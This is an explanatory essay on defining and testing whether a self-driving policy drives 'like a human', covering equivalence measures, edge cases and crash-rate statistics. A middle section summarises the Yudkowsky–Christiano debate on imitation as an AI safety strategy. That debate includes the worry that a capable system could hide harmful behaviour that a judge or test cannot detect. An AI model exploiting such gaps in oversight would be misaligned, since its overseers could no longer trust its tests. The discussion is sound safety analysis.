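# "Drive a car exactly like a human" as a specification, and why average-case behavioural equivalence is hard to define

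## What the instruction asks for, and the terms needed to discuss it

Engineers who build self-driving cars often use human driving as their model, both to train the software and to judge the result. The instruction "Drive a car exactly like a human" expresses that aim. It may not work as an engineering requirement, although most people will think they know what it means. Human drivers differ from one another, and the same driver varies from one occasion to the next, even in ordinary situations such as a traffic light turning yellow.

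### A light turns yellow

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 35 metres from the stop line when the light turns yellow. At a steady speed it reaches the line in 2.5 seconds, so if the yellow lasts three seconds it can cross before the red. It can also stop at the line by braking at a constant 2.8 metres per second squared (m/s²) or so, which is its speed squared divided by twice the distance. That is firm braking but not harsh. To follow the instruction, the car has to do whichever of the two a human would do.

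In *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer*, Khoshkdahan, Laskov and Vinel (2026) studied this question with thirty licensed drivers. Each drove the same Audi along a straight, empty road towards a portable traffic light, which changed when the car reached a preset distance. From 392 approaches in which the drivers were free to choose, the researchers estimated the probability of going on for each combination of speed and distance. People mostly stopped when stopping took little braking, and the probability of going on rose sharply as the braking needed increased. The estimated probability was between 40 and 60 percent in a region of hesitation, mostly where stopping required braking at 2 to 4 m/s². The car in the example falls within that range, so some people would stop it and others would not.

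Outside this region, most drivers make the same choice. *Characterizing Driver Behavior on Signalized Intersection Approaches* reports a field test with 60 participants in which everyone braked when the light changed five seconds before the line, and 9 percent braked when it changed very late. The region is also narrow. In *Statistical and Behavioral Modeling of Driver Behavior on Signalized Intersection Approaches*, Amer (2010) found that drivers doing about 72 km/h on a Virginia test track split evenly when they were 3.1 seconds from the line. At 3.6 to 3.8 seconds, nine in ten stopped.

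Part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between drivers. In *Investigating Personalized Driving Behaviors in Dilemma Zones*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) put four volunteers in a driving simulator and gave each of them 30 approaches to the stretch of road where drivers typically hesitate. One driver kept going in 70 percent of approaches, two in 50 percent and one in 23 percent. The sample is small, and the drivers did not face identical approaches because starting speeds and positions were random. Still, their habits seem to differ in kind. The boldest driver seldom stopped from closer than 70 metres, while the most hesitant would brake from 40. In the German data, a model that predicted the choice from speed and required braking was right 92 percent of the time when its training data included other runs by the same drivers, and 88 percent of the time when it did not. Khoshkdahan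 and colleagues attribute such drops in accuracy to personal thresholds that the model could no longer use.

A single driver's behaviour also varies. Qin and colleagues saw individual drivers choose differently from similar starting states. In a simulator study of motorway driving, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), people on average drove faster and followed more closely over the course of four drives, probably because they were getting used to the task. Some people are more consistent than others. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) measured how widely each driver's style varied in the same vehicle, and the mild drivers' styles mostly varied least. A driver who is tired or late for work may well decide differently from day to day, but these experiments document variation only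 from one approach, or one drive, to the next.

### The vocabulary

A self-driving car's *policy* is the rule that turns what the car has sensed into steering, braking and acceleration. It is now usually a trained neural network. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes one, trained in simulation, that takes in the car's own state, up to 31 other road users within 50 metres and up to 128 nearby pieces of road, and outputs an action. The network has some 650,000 adjustable numbers. It is a *black-box policy*, meaning that people can run it and observe what it does but cannot read its inner workings as rules. An engineer can watch what it does at a yellow light, but will not find a line among the numbers that reads "brake if stopping takes less than 3 m/s²".

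The missing line would be a *specification*, a statement of required behaviour precise enough that a given system either meets it or does not. Anyone with a test track can check a car against "stop whenever stopping takes less than 3 m/s², and otherwise go on" without knowing how the car works inside. But that rule describes people poorly. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found no fixed threshold. Drivers switched from stopping to going at about 3 to 4 m/s² when the light changed far ahead of them, and at about 2 to 3 m/s² when it changed close by. "Stop when a human would stop" sounds faithful to people, but it can't be tested in the region of hesitation, because a car that stops and a car that goes on both comply with it there.

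Calling two drivers the same despite such variation requires a measure and a tolerance. *Behavioural equivalence* means that what two drivers do differs by no more than the tolerance on that measure, whatever goes on inside them. Whether two drivers are equivalent can therefore depend on the measure. In the simulator of Qin and colleagues, two drivers each went on at exactly half of the yellow lights, so they are equivalent on that measure. But one ran a red light in 13 percent of approaches and the other in 30 percent, so they are equivalent on red lights only if the tolerance is at least 17 percentage points.

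The policy is one part of an *automated driving system*. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines most of this vocabulary, uses the term only for systems that perform the complete driving task, including crash avoidance. The West Virginia Legislature's *Fully Autonomous Vehicle Act* explicitly excludes choosing the destination from that task, so the instruction to drive like a human is about how the car drives, not where it goes. FAME's *Automated driving system* (2024), an entry in a European project's glossary, adds that the system operates in a specific *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions for which its developer designed it. The West Virginia definition also covers systems without such a limit. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives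 two examples of these domains: freeway traffic jams, and a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A system designed for freeway jams should never encounter a yellow light, so its developer need not specify what it would do at one.

The *situation distribution* is the set of driving situations considered within those conditions, together with how often each occurs. It affects how people drive as well as how the cars do. Amer describes an earlier test-track experiment in which the light turned yellow on 20 of every 24 approaches. Those drivers seemed more willing to stop close to the line than drivers in ordinary traffic, which Amer attributes to how often they saw yellow lights. A car designed to copy them would drive like people on a test track, even in ordinary traffic.

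*Average-case* performance is performance averaged over situations, each weighted by how often it occurs. An *edge case* is a situation so rare that it hardly affects the average, though the outcome may be severe. For example, a driving policy might act just as people would in 99,999 of 100,000 approaches to a junction, but fail to brake in the remaining one, where a child runs out from behind a parked van. Few people would want this car, even though it matches human drivers in 99.999 percent of approaches.

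There are also two ways to run the comparison. In an *open-loop test*, the engineer plays the policy a recording of a person braking for the light and compares how hard the policy would brake at each instant with how hard the person did. The policy's output has no effect on the car in the recording. In a *closed-loop test*, the policy drives, and its actions determine what it faces next. If it starts braking half a second late in the example above, it has 28 metres left instead of 35 and needs to brake at 3.4 m/s² instead of 2.8. It then has to handle a situation that may not appear in any recording. In the open-loop test, the same delay would count as a brief mismatch and have no consequences.

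A test can be closed-loop for one car but not for the rest of the traffic. In one test by Cornelisse and colleagues, the policy controls a single car while all other traffic follows recorded paths. If the policy brakes where the original driver did not, the car behind may run into it because it cannot react. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore separate the collisions that the policy caused from the others.

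### Three readings of the instruction

"Exactly like a human" can mean that the car *copies* people, doing what they do in each situation about as often as they do it. It can mean that the car is *indistinguishable* from a person, so that someone watching cannot tell whether a person or the car is driving. Or it can mean *equal outcomes*, where the car does as well as a person on crashes, injuries and similar measures, even if it drives differently. Each meaning has a formal version (respectively, a distance between two patterns of behaviour, a limit on how often a judge guesses right, and a comparison of crash rates), but the three differ even when stated informally.

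Suppose a car never exceeds the speed limit on a road where most of the traffic runs a little above it. It is reasonable to expect that this hypothetical car would have fewer or milder crashes than the drivers around it, although impatient overtaking by drivers behind it might offset some of the benefit. Its outcomes would then be at least as good as a human driver's, but it would not drive like a human, and anyone with a record of its speeds could easily tell the difference.

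The reverse case is more worrying. A car could match human speeds, following distances and hesitations at yellow lights, and react badly only when a child runs into the road. A passenger could ride in it for months without noticing anything odd. No test of ordinary length would distinguish it from a human driver, even though its outcomes would be worse.

Copying human drivers is different from being indistinguishable from them, though Cornelisse more or less joins the two in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. Cornelisse grants that "human-like" has several meanings and settles on "blending in", or behaving in a way that is statistically consistent with human drivers. But a car could reproduce the choices of the whole population by imitating a different recorded driver at every junction, and a regular passenger would wonder why it drives like a cautious person at one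 light and a hurried one at the next. A faithful copy would also repeat human faults, such as running red lights, which all four of Qin and colleagues' drivers did. Cornelisse considers a driver that follows recorded human paths exactly but never collides or leaves the road, and points out that a widely used measure of realism rates this driver as *less* human than one that repeats the errors, even though someone who asked for equal outcomes would be happy with the error-free driver.

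Legal requirements tend to concern how well a car drives rather than how closely its driving resembles a human's. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted global rules in 2026 requiring automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver.

### Why people are the standard at all

Human drivers vary widely and many run red lights, but there are two reasons to want a car that drives like them. The first is that everybody else on the road expects it. The driver behind at the yellow light is also guessing whether the car in front will stop, and a wrong guess can end in a rear-end collision. Cornelisse and colleagues describe driving as a game in which players have their own aims but must coordinate through shared norms and conventions. A car that follows its own conventions is dangerous even if they are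 consistent and, taken alone, sensible. The second reason is that recorded human driving is widely available, while nobody has written a complete list of rules for good driving. New recordings are slow to gather, but the public Waymo Open Motion Dataset alone offers some 500,000 training scenes of nine seconds each, or about 52 days of driving. A rule such as "reach the destination safely" leaves out so much that, as Cornelisse and colleagues remark, a policy trained on it might learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Developers can add terms to the objective by hand until the odd behaviour stops, and an earlier system called GIGAFLOW needed nine, each individually tuned. Recorded driving supplies the same constraints without anyone having to think of them in advance, but it also includes everything else the recorded drivers did.

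## Five choices that turn the phrase into a definition

People who ask for human-like driving often describe it in terms that are hard to test. *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow* (2025), for example, describes it as the sensitivity, flexibility, adaptability and social awareness that human drivers naturally show. An engineer can't tell from these qualities alone whether a particular car passes. To test that, somebody has to decide whose driving counts, which situations to include, what to observe, how to measure a difference, and how much difference to allow over how long a drive.

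### The choices

The human in the instruction could be one particular driver, a random driver from the whole population, or a member of some better group. The simulated traffic in *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025) includes cautious, aggressive, drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That mix is sensible for exposing weaknesses in self-driving software, but a poor one for a car to copy. The choice also changes the death rate. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, reports 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), and 30 percent of those deaths were in crashes involving a driver over the alcohol limit. Excluding those deaths lowers the rate to 0.83, although a fair comparison would also exclude the miles drunk drivers covered.

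The definition needs to specify how much each situation counts, as well as which situations to include. When Cornelisse and colleagues tested policies trained with a little human data, the policies caused collisions in about 0.7 percent of a random sample of scenes and in 2.1 to 2.8 percent of the 200 most difficult scenes. Both figures are averages for the same kind of policy, and an engineer could defend using either.

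An engineer has to choose whether to compare the positions of the pedals and steering wheel, the path of the car, or only the outcome. Matching the pedals may not produce the same path, because the same pressure on the brake stops one car sooner than another. Matching the path may not be enough unless the comparison includes timing. The policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained without human data was typically 2.4 metres to one side of the recorded human, but 13.3 metres ahead or behind, mostly because it drove very fast.

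Another choice is the distance, the rule that turns the observed differences into a number. It could be a gap in metres, between probabilities or between crash rates. These distances can rank the same policies in opposite orders, as the crate example below shows.

Finally, the definition needs a tolerance and a length of driving to which it applies. Cornelisse finds no clear notion of "human-like enough", and warns that beyond some point a policy that scores better on a realism benchmark is only copying errors in the data. Length matters because small differences accumulate. One strange decision in a ten-minute test might be bad luck, but a car that makes one every ten minutes for a year has a serious defect.

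### Six meanings of "the same"

Suppose π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and h(a | s) is the probability that a human does. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of situations and actions in a drive. If we fix the starting situations and how other traffic behaves, each driver produces each possible trajectory with some probability. "The same" could then mean at least six things.

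| Equivalence | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Same action | In every situation the human has only one possible action, and the policy always takes it |
| Same action probabilities | In every situation, π(a given s) equals h(a given s) for every action |
| Same trajectories | Every possible drive is equally probable for both |
| Same summary statistics | Chosen figures agree, such as mean speed or the spread of following distances |
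| Same outcome rates | Crashes, injuries or other chosen outcomes are equally frequent |
| Indistinguishable to a judge | A given judge with given evidence does no better than chance at telling them apart |

"Same action" is the strictest of these and implies the same action probabilities. The same action probabilities imply the same trajectories only if both drivers face the same traffic and the description of the situation includes everything that affects the human's choice, such as what this driver did at earlier lights. If the trajectories are the same, so are the summary statistics and outcome rates, because both can be calculated from complete records of the drives. A judge who sees only the drives also can't tell the drivers apart.

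None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, two drivers with the same trajectories may differ in how they would act in a situation that neither ever encounters. The three weakest equivalences also do not generally imply one another.

Theorists often measure how far apart two drivers are by the *total variation distance*. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same possibilities x, it is half the sum of the differences in probability:

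TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

If people stop at a certain yellow light 60 percent of the time and the policy stops 50 percent of the time, the probabilities of stopping and of going on each differ by 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. The distance ranges from zero, when the distributions are identical, to one, when they do not overlap.

The total variation distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. If the distributions of two drivers' trajectories on a trip are 0.01 apart, their chances of crashing on that trip differ by at most 0.01. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses a more general form of this property to limit how much worse an imitator can do than its expert. A judge who sees one trip, equally likely to come from either driver, can identify the driver with probability at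 most ½ + ½ TV, or 50.5 percent in this case.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) uses another distance, the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. It cites a result that imitation is, in a worst-case sense, essentially equivalent to learning the expert's distribution of trajectories, as measured by this distance. That is a reason to compare whole drives and not only single decisions.

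Whether a judge finds two drivers equivalent depends heavily on who the judge is. *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test in linked driving simulators. One person drove straight on at a junction without traffic lights while another car, controlled by either a person or the model, turned left. Once both cars were through, the first driver said whether a person or the model had controlled the other car and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers concluded that their model was already quite close to real drivers in human-likeness. But the test covered only one left turn, judged by another driver. A passenger, or an analyst with a month of recordings, might easily notice more.

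"No better than chance" also needs a definition. In *Navigates Like Me* (2023), a study of how characters move around a video game, a character passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the judges' accuracy and chance. With very few judges, almost any character would pass.

### The average path hits the obstacle

Suppose a crate has fallen onto a wide road. Half of drivers pass two metres to the left of its centre and half pass two metres to the right, so their average path goes through the crate.

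An engineer who scores policies by their mean squared distance from human paths would prefer the path into the crate. A car that drives into the crate is two metres from every human driver, so its score is 4. A car that always passes on the left matches half the drivers exactly and is four metres from the others, so its score is 8, the average of 0 and 16. By this measure, the car that crashes is more human-like, because the mean path always minimises the mean squared distance.

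Total variation applied to the choice between left, right and straight on gives the opposite order. The car that hits the crate is at distance 1, since no human does that. The car that always goes left is at 0.5, and a car that picks left or right with equal probability is at 0.

Total variation is not always the right measure. If people always passed at exactly two metres and a car always passed at 2.01 metres, their exact paths would never coincide and the distance would be 1, the same as for the car that crashes. Someone has to group similar paths before using total variation, which means deciding which differences matter. Cornelisse notes that a widely used realism benchmark leaves the average gap in metres out of its overall score because human driving has no single correct path.

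### A coin toss at every yellow light

Suppose half of drivers always stop at a yellow light and the other half never do. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each light also stops half the time, so the total variation distance between the policy and the population is zero if the engineer compares them one light at a time.

Ten lights allow 1,024 possible sequences of stopping and going, and the coin makes them all equally likely. Drivers in the population produce only two of these, ten stops or no stops, so the policy behaves like one of them in about one trial in 512. The total variation distance over ten lights is therefore 511/512, almost the maximum. A judge can only guess after seeing one light, but can be right 99.9 percent of the time after seeing all ten.

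The remedy is a policy that tosses the coin once, before the first light, and sticks to the result. This policy matches the population over any number of lights. At any single light, it behaves the same as the policy that tosses again each time, so testing each light separately cannot distinguish the two.

Some formal definitions of imitation would also miss the difference. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives two. The first requires the imitator to earn nearly the same average reward per step as the expert, for any reward between 0 and 1. The second requires it to produce each combination of situation and action about as often as the expert does. If the expert were this population, and the situation did not include the driver's past choices, the coin-tossing policy would satisfy both perfectly, because neither depends on how one decision relates to the next. However,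 the paper assumes a single expert with a single policy, so it does not claim to handle a mixed population.

The mismatch may also affect safety. A driver who has followed the car through three yellow lights may expect it to go through the fourth, and be too close when it stops.

### A million miles contains 1.2 billion decisions

Policies in Cornelisse and colleagues' simulator make ten decisions a second. At an average of 30 miles per hour, driving a million miles takes about 33,333 hours, or 120 million seconds, so a policy makes 1.2 billion decisions. If it deviates from what a human would do in only one decision in a million, it still deviates 1,200 times.

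NHTSA estimates that there were 6,180,241 police-reported crashes in the US in 2024, over 3.294 trillion vehicle miles. That is 1.88 crashes per million miles, so the policy would deviate about 640 times for every crash on human-driven roads. This ratio depends on which crashes are counted. The National Safety Council estimates 13.1 million crashes for the same year because it includes unreported ones. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) covers a narrower group of 2.88 million crashes, in which a passenger vehicle needed towing or someone outside a motor vehicle was hurt.

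| Crashes counted | US total, 2024 | Per million miles | Deviations per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including unreported | 13.1 million | 3.98 | 300 |
| Police-reported | 6.18 million | 1.88 | 640 |
| Police-reported, with a tow or a person outside hurt | 2.88 million | 0.87 | 1,370 |
| Fatal | 36,297 | 0.011 | 109,000 |

Most of the 1,200 deviations might be harmless, such as braking slightly differently for a tenth of a second. But we can't tell from the rate of agreement where the deviations fall. A three-second emergency contains 30 decisions, so 1,200 deviations are enough to get every decision wrong in 40 emergencies. That is about twenty times the number of police-reported crashes in the same distance.

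Suppose an engineer wants to rule this out by setting a tolerance that keeps the crash rate from rising by more than a tenth, but knows nothing about which deviations are dangerous. The engineer has to assume that each one could cause a crash, so the tolerance can be at most 0.19 deviations per million miles, or one decision in 6.4 billion.

Measuring whole trips instead of decisions does not solve the problem. By NHTSA's figures, 10.9 million vehicles were in police-reported crashes in 2024, or 3.3 per million vehicle miles, so a human's chance of being in one on a ten-mile trip is about 3 in 100,000. If the policy's trips are within a total variation distance of 0.01 of human trips, its chance of a crash could be as high as 1 in 100, about 300 times the human rate. The tolerance allows such a rate but does not make it likely.

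The length of the drive also matters. A lemma in *Sample Efficient Imitation Learning via Reward Function Trained in Advance* (2021) implies that the distance between two sequences is at most the sum of the expected distances at each step. With a distance of one in a million per decision, that sum reaches 1 after a million decisions, or about 28 hours of driving, and beyond that the lemma guarantees nothing. For a running total such as time lost, the guarantee in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) weakens with the square of the number of decisions.

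### The car changes what it is averaged over

The examples so far have taken the situations as given, but a driver's own behaviour affects which ones come up. Someone who follows closely has to brake hard more often, and someone who hesitates at junctions gets overtaken more.

If d(s) is the share of driving that a driver spends in situation s, and m(s) is how much the policy differs from a human there, the average difference is Σ d(s) m(s). But d(s) could be the human's share or the policy's. Suppose people spend 1 percent of their driving within a second of the car in front, while the policy spends 10 percent there because it closes gaps a little more readily, and that the policy brakes differently from people a fifth of the time when it is that close. This adds 0.2 percentage points to the average difference if d(s) is the human's share, but 2 points if it is the policy's.

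Both averages are legitimate, but they measure different things. The first measures what the policy would do in the situations people usually encounter, and an engineer can compute it from recordings. The second measures what happens when the policy itself drives, which is what matters to other road users. Its weights are not fixed, because any change to the policy can change how often each situation occurs. *Sample Efficient Imitation Learning via Reward Function Trained in Advance* includes the underlying theorem that, among policies that respond only to the current situation, exactly one policy produces each pattern of how often situations and actions occur together. Cornelisse and colleagues account for this in training by penalising differences from human behaviour in the situations that the policy itself reaches.

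Other drivers' reactions change the average further. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies in traffic that followed recorded human paths. These policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of scenes in such traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2 percent when copies of the same policy drove the other cars. A car that behaves acceptably as the only one of its kind may behave worse once there are many of them, even with the same software.

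A definition can avoid some of this by fixing the starting conditions and how other road users respond, then letting the driving determine which situations arise. This makes the average well defined, but the result then depends on a model of how people react to the car, and that model must also be accurate.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on imitating people

The question of how close an imitation has to be also came up in a debate about advanced AI. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano had proposed building a powerful system in stages, by combining many weaker agents and then training a new agent to imitate the combination. Yudkowsky doubted that the system would stay safe.

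He did see a strong attraction in imitation. Usually a developer can check that a system does a task, but not that it does the task and nothing else. A program that solves a Rubik's Cube might also send out phone signals as a side effect of how it uses the computer's memory. Testing it on cubes would not reveal the signals. An exact imitation of a person would avoid the problem, because its output would have only the properties that the person's output has.

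Yudkowsky objects that real imitations are inexact, so the safety guarantee depends on how they differ from the original. He asks "under what kind of distance metric is the imperfect imitation 'near' to the original?" and considers three answers. If the outputs are only numerically close, he expects the guarantee to disappear quickly when something clever chooses the small differences. If the imitation is known for certain to differ from Christiano only in being five IQ points less intelligent, he thinks the guarantee is fairly good. If the imitation only passes a Turing test, in which a human judge can't tell it from a person, he thinks there is no guarantee about anything the judge can't detect.

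He also argues that exact imitation requires more than superior skill. It's easier to build a Go program that beats the historical master Shuusaku than one whose play a scholar can't distinguish from his. Likewise, a person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An imitator needs all the abilities of the thing it imitates as well as its own. Yudkowsky concludes that a system able to imitate a whole person exactly would already be powerful enough to be dangerous.

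Christiano agrees with much of this. He accepts that perfect imitation would solve the problem of hidden side effects, but he thinks it implausible and does not rely on it. He would rather have a more capable overseer inspect how the weaker system reaches its decisions, and have researchers find situations where the system is likely to do harm, or prove that it won't. He calls both hard problems. His imitations could make mistakes "all over the place" as long as they were not pursuing harmful aims, so the two disagree mainly about whether that weaker condition is achievable.

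The broader dispute has continued. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including some by Yudkowsky and Christiano, and explain why they think the arguments fail. Even if they are right, a system trained to imitate human drivers could still drive badly.

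### The argument applied to driving

Yudkowsky's point about judges largely applies to cars too. Passing a test of one left turn guarantees nothing about how the car will respond to a child running into the road. Yudkowsky was worried about a system intelligent enough to hide things from the judge, whereas a small driving network's faults can go unnoticed because the situations that would reveal them are rare. Collisions are easy to see, so enough driving would expose the faults. That makes the problem easier in principle, though people may get hurt before anyone has done enough driving.

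The driving counterpart of his slightly less intelligent imitation is a car that drives exactly like a certain person but reacts a tenth of a second later. At 50 km/h it travels 1.4 metres further before braking, and an engineer could work out the consequences at every junction. A fixed delay is a much better tolerance than "99.9999 percent agreement" because it limits the kind of difference, not only how often differences occur. But nobody can establish by looking at a black-box policy that a delay is its only difference from people.

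The claim that imitation is harder than skill holds up less well, because doing what other people expect is part of driving well, whereas a Go player can win with moves that no human would make. When Cornelisse and colleagues tested policies in recorded traffic, the one trained without human data finished 96.7 percent of its drives without a collision or leaving the road. The best pure imitator, trained on 52 days of recordings, managed 65.4 percent but scored higher on resemblance to human driving, 0.755 to 0.680. Those results seem to show skill without likeness, as Yudkowsky would expect. However, most of the imitator's failures came from not reaching the destination in time, and it caused collisions in fewer scenes, 1.6 percent against 2.1 percent. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the other policy's training cut the share of scenes in which it caused a collision to about 0.7 percent.

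Christiano makes the best case against copying in a separate Arbital post, *Against mimicry*. In his example, a person stacks some blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95 percent of the time. The other 5 percent of the time, the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person. Under several natural definitions of imitation, the robot should fail every time, because failing is the only thing that both of them do. The person wants the robot to succeed slowly, even though no human ever stacks the blocks that way.

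Total variation can't distinguish a useless robot from a useful one here, but comparing outcome rates can. A robot that always fails is at a distance of 0.95 from the person. A robot that fails 5 percent of the time and otherwise succeeds slowly is at the same distance, even though it succeeds as often as the person.

The same could happen on a motorway ramp. Suppose 95 percent of drivers accelerate briskly and merge, while 5 percent lose their nerve and stop at the end of the ramp. An automated lorry is too heavy to accelerate briskly, so it could either merge gently into a longer gap, which none of these drivers does, or stop at the end of the ramp every time. If the specification rewards matching what people do, the lorry should stop.

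In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, Christiano suggests that the human should adapt by trying to complete the task in a way the machine can copy, while a second program tries to tell the two apart. For the lorry, this would mean recording people who merge gently on purpose. It might well work, but it changes whose driving counts, from people driving as they normally do to people driving so that a machine can copy them. Christiano also accepts, in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, that learning to imitate is often harder than reaching the goal by other means.

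His answer to Yudkowsky suggests that developers could use imitation for ordinary driving, where a small deviation rarely matters, and look separately for situations in which the policy is likely to do harm. The case of the child behind the parked van would then have its own requirement, such as a maximum stopping distance, regardless of what human drivers do on average.

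## What testing a black box can establish

Once somebody has made all five choices, an engineer still has to find out whether a policy meets the definition. With a black-box policy, that means running it and counting outcomes. Crashes are the easiest outcome to count, but the rarer they are, the more driving it takes to learn anything from them.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a fleet of cars running the policy drives n miles and nobody dies. If the true rate is p deaths per mile, and each mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the engineer sets this chance to 5 percent:

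e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

After n miles without an event, the engineer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the event rate is at most about 3/n per mile. This is called the *rule of three*.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

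The latest official full-year rate is almost the same. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 272 million miles. For the first half of 2026, Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an NHTSA estimate of 1.02, although the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the same six months. The rate varies much more by state than by agency. In NHTSA's 2025 estimates, the fleet would need 637 million miles without a death to show that it matches drivers in Rhode Island, where the rate is lowest at 0.47, and 188 million in New Mexico, where it is highest at 1.59.

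Requiring a clean record is also a strict test of equivalence. A fleet exactly as safe as American drivers would average three deaths in 272 million miles, so it would have only a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate would do so about 22 percent of the time. If one death occurs, the engineer needs 431 million miles in total to show with the same confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers.

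The calculation wrongly assumes that every mile is equally risky. This matters less if the test miles resemble those the fleet will later drive, but a clean record on sunny freeways is no evidence about icy junctions.

### Showing a difference, or the lack of one

To show that a fleet is safer than people, the engineer has to compare two rates. If H is the human rate and λ is the fleet's true rate, the mileage needed is approximately

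n = λ (1.645 + 0.842)² / (H − λ)²

A test should have at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly declaring a fleet safer than human drivers, and it should give a truly safer fleet an 80 percent chance of passing. For a fleet with 20 percent fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock calculate that this takes about 11 billion miles of driving. Without the 80 percent requirement, 5 billion miles are enough, but the fleet then has only an even chance of passing. Halving the difference in deaths roughly quadruples the mileage, and demonstrating a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

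The mileage needed to detect a difference between two rates grows without limit as the difference shrinks to zero, so no amount of driving can show that the rates are exactly equal. But driving can show that the fleet is not worse than human drivers by more than a chosen margin. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*, and Kalra and Paddock mention it as a possible alternative. If the margin is one tenth and the fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers, the same kind of formula gives about 56 billion miles for a test that compares death rates.

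| What the engineer wants to show | Deaths, at the 2013 rate of 1.09 | Deaths, at the 2025 rate of 1.10 | Reported crashes, at the 2013 rate of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a clean record | 275 million miles | 272 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 8.7 billion | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, when it is 20 percent lower | 11.3 billion | 11.2 billion | 65 million |
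| Rate at most a tenth above the human one, when they are equal | 57 billion | 56 billion | 330 million |

The rates are per 100 million miles. The first three rows follow Kalra and Paddock's method, and the last row extends it.

Crash rates are more practical to measure than death rates because crashes are more common, so measuring them takes far fewer miles. But a fleet might crash less often than human drivers and still have more fatal crashes, if its rare failures happen at high speed.

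Kalra and Paddock describe their figures as optimistic because they treat the human rate as fixed and known. Police never hear about many crashes, so the rate is uncertain, and it would change during a test lasting centuries. According to NHTSA, there were 1.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2014, 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. A fleet that matched the drivers of 2021 would have a death rate 25 percent higher than the drivers of 2025.

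### Comparing everything at once

An engineer who wants the car to copy people, and not just to crash as rarely as they do, has to compare whole patterns of behaviour. Computer scientists study an idealised version of this problem. In *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017), the tester has a full description of one distribution over n possible outcomes (n no longer means miles) and can draw samples from another. It must decide whether the two distributions are identical or at least ε apart in total variation distance. If the distance is above zero but below ε, the test can give either answer.

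The number of samples needed grows as √n/ε², and *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) notes that this many is enough for any known reference distribution. This is much less than n because the tester does not need to see every outcome. For example, if all outcomes should be equally likely, repeats begin to appear after roughly √n samples, much as two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. Too many repeats show that the outcomes are not equally likely.

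But nobody knows the distribution of human driving. There are only recordings, so the tester has to sample both sides. For this case, Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, prove that the number of samples needed grows as the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √n/ε². Their test counts how often each outcome i occurs in the two sets of samples, Xᵢ and Yᵢ, and adds up

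Z = Σ [(Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ] / (Xᵢ + Yᵢ)

The squared difference measures the disagreement, and subtracting the two counts removes the part expected from chance alone. If the distributions are identical, Z averages zero. The tester declares them different when Z is too large.

Suppose an engineer describes each moment of driving by ten features, such as speed, distance to the car ahead and braking, and sorts each feature into ten bins. That allows 10¹⁰ (ten billion) combinations. With ε = 0.01, the first formula gives 10⁵ × 10⁴, or a billion samples. The second formula, for sampling both sides, gives about 2.2 billion samples from each. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

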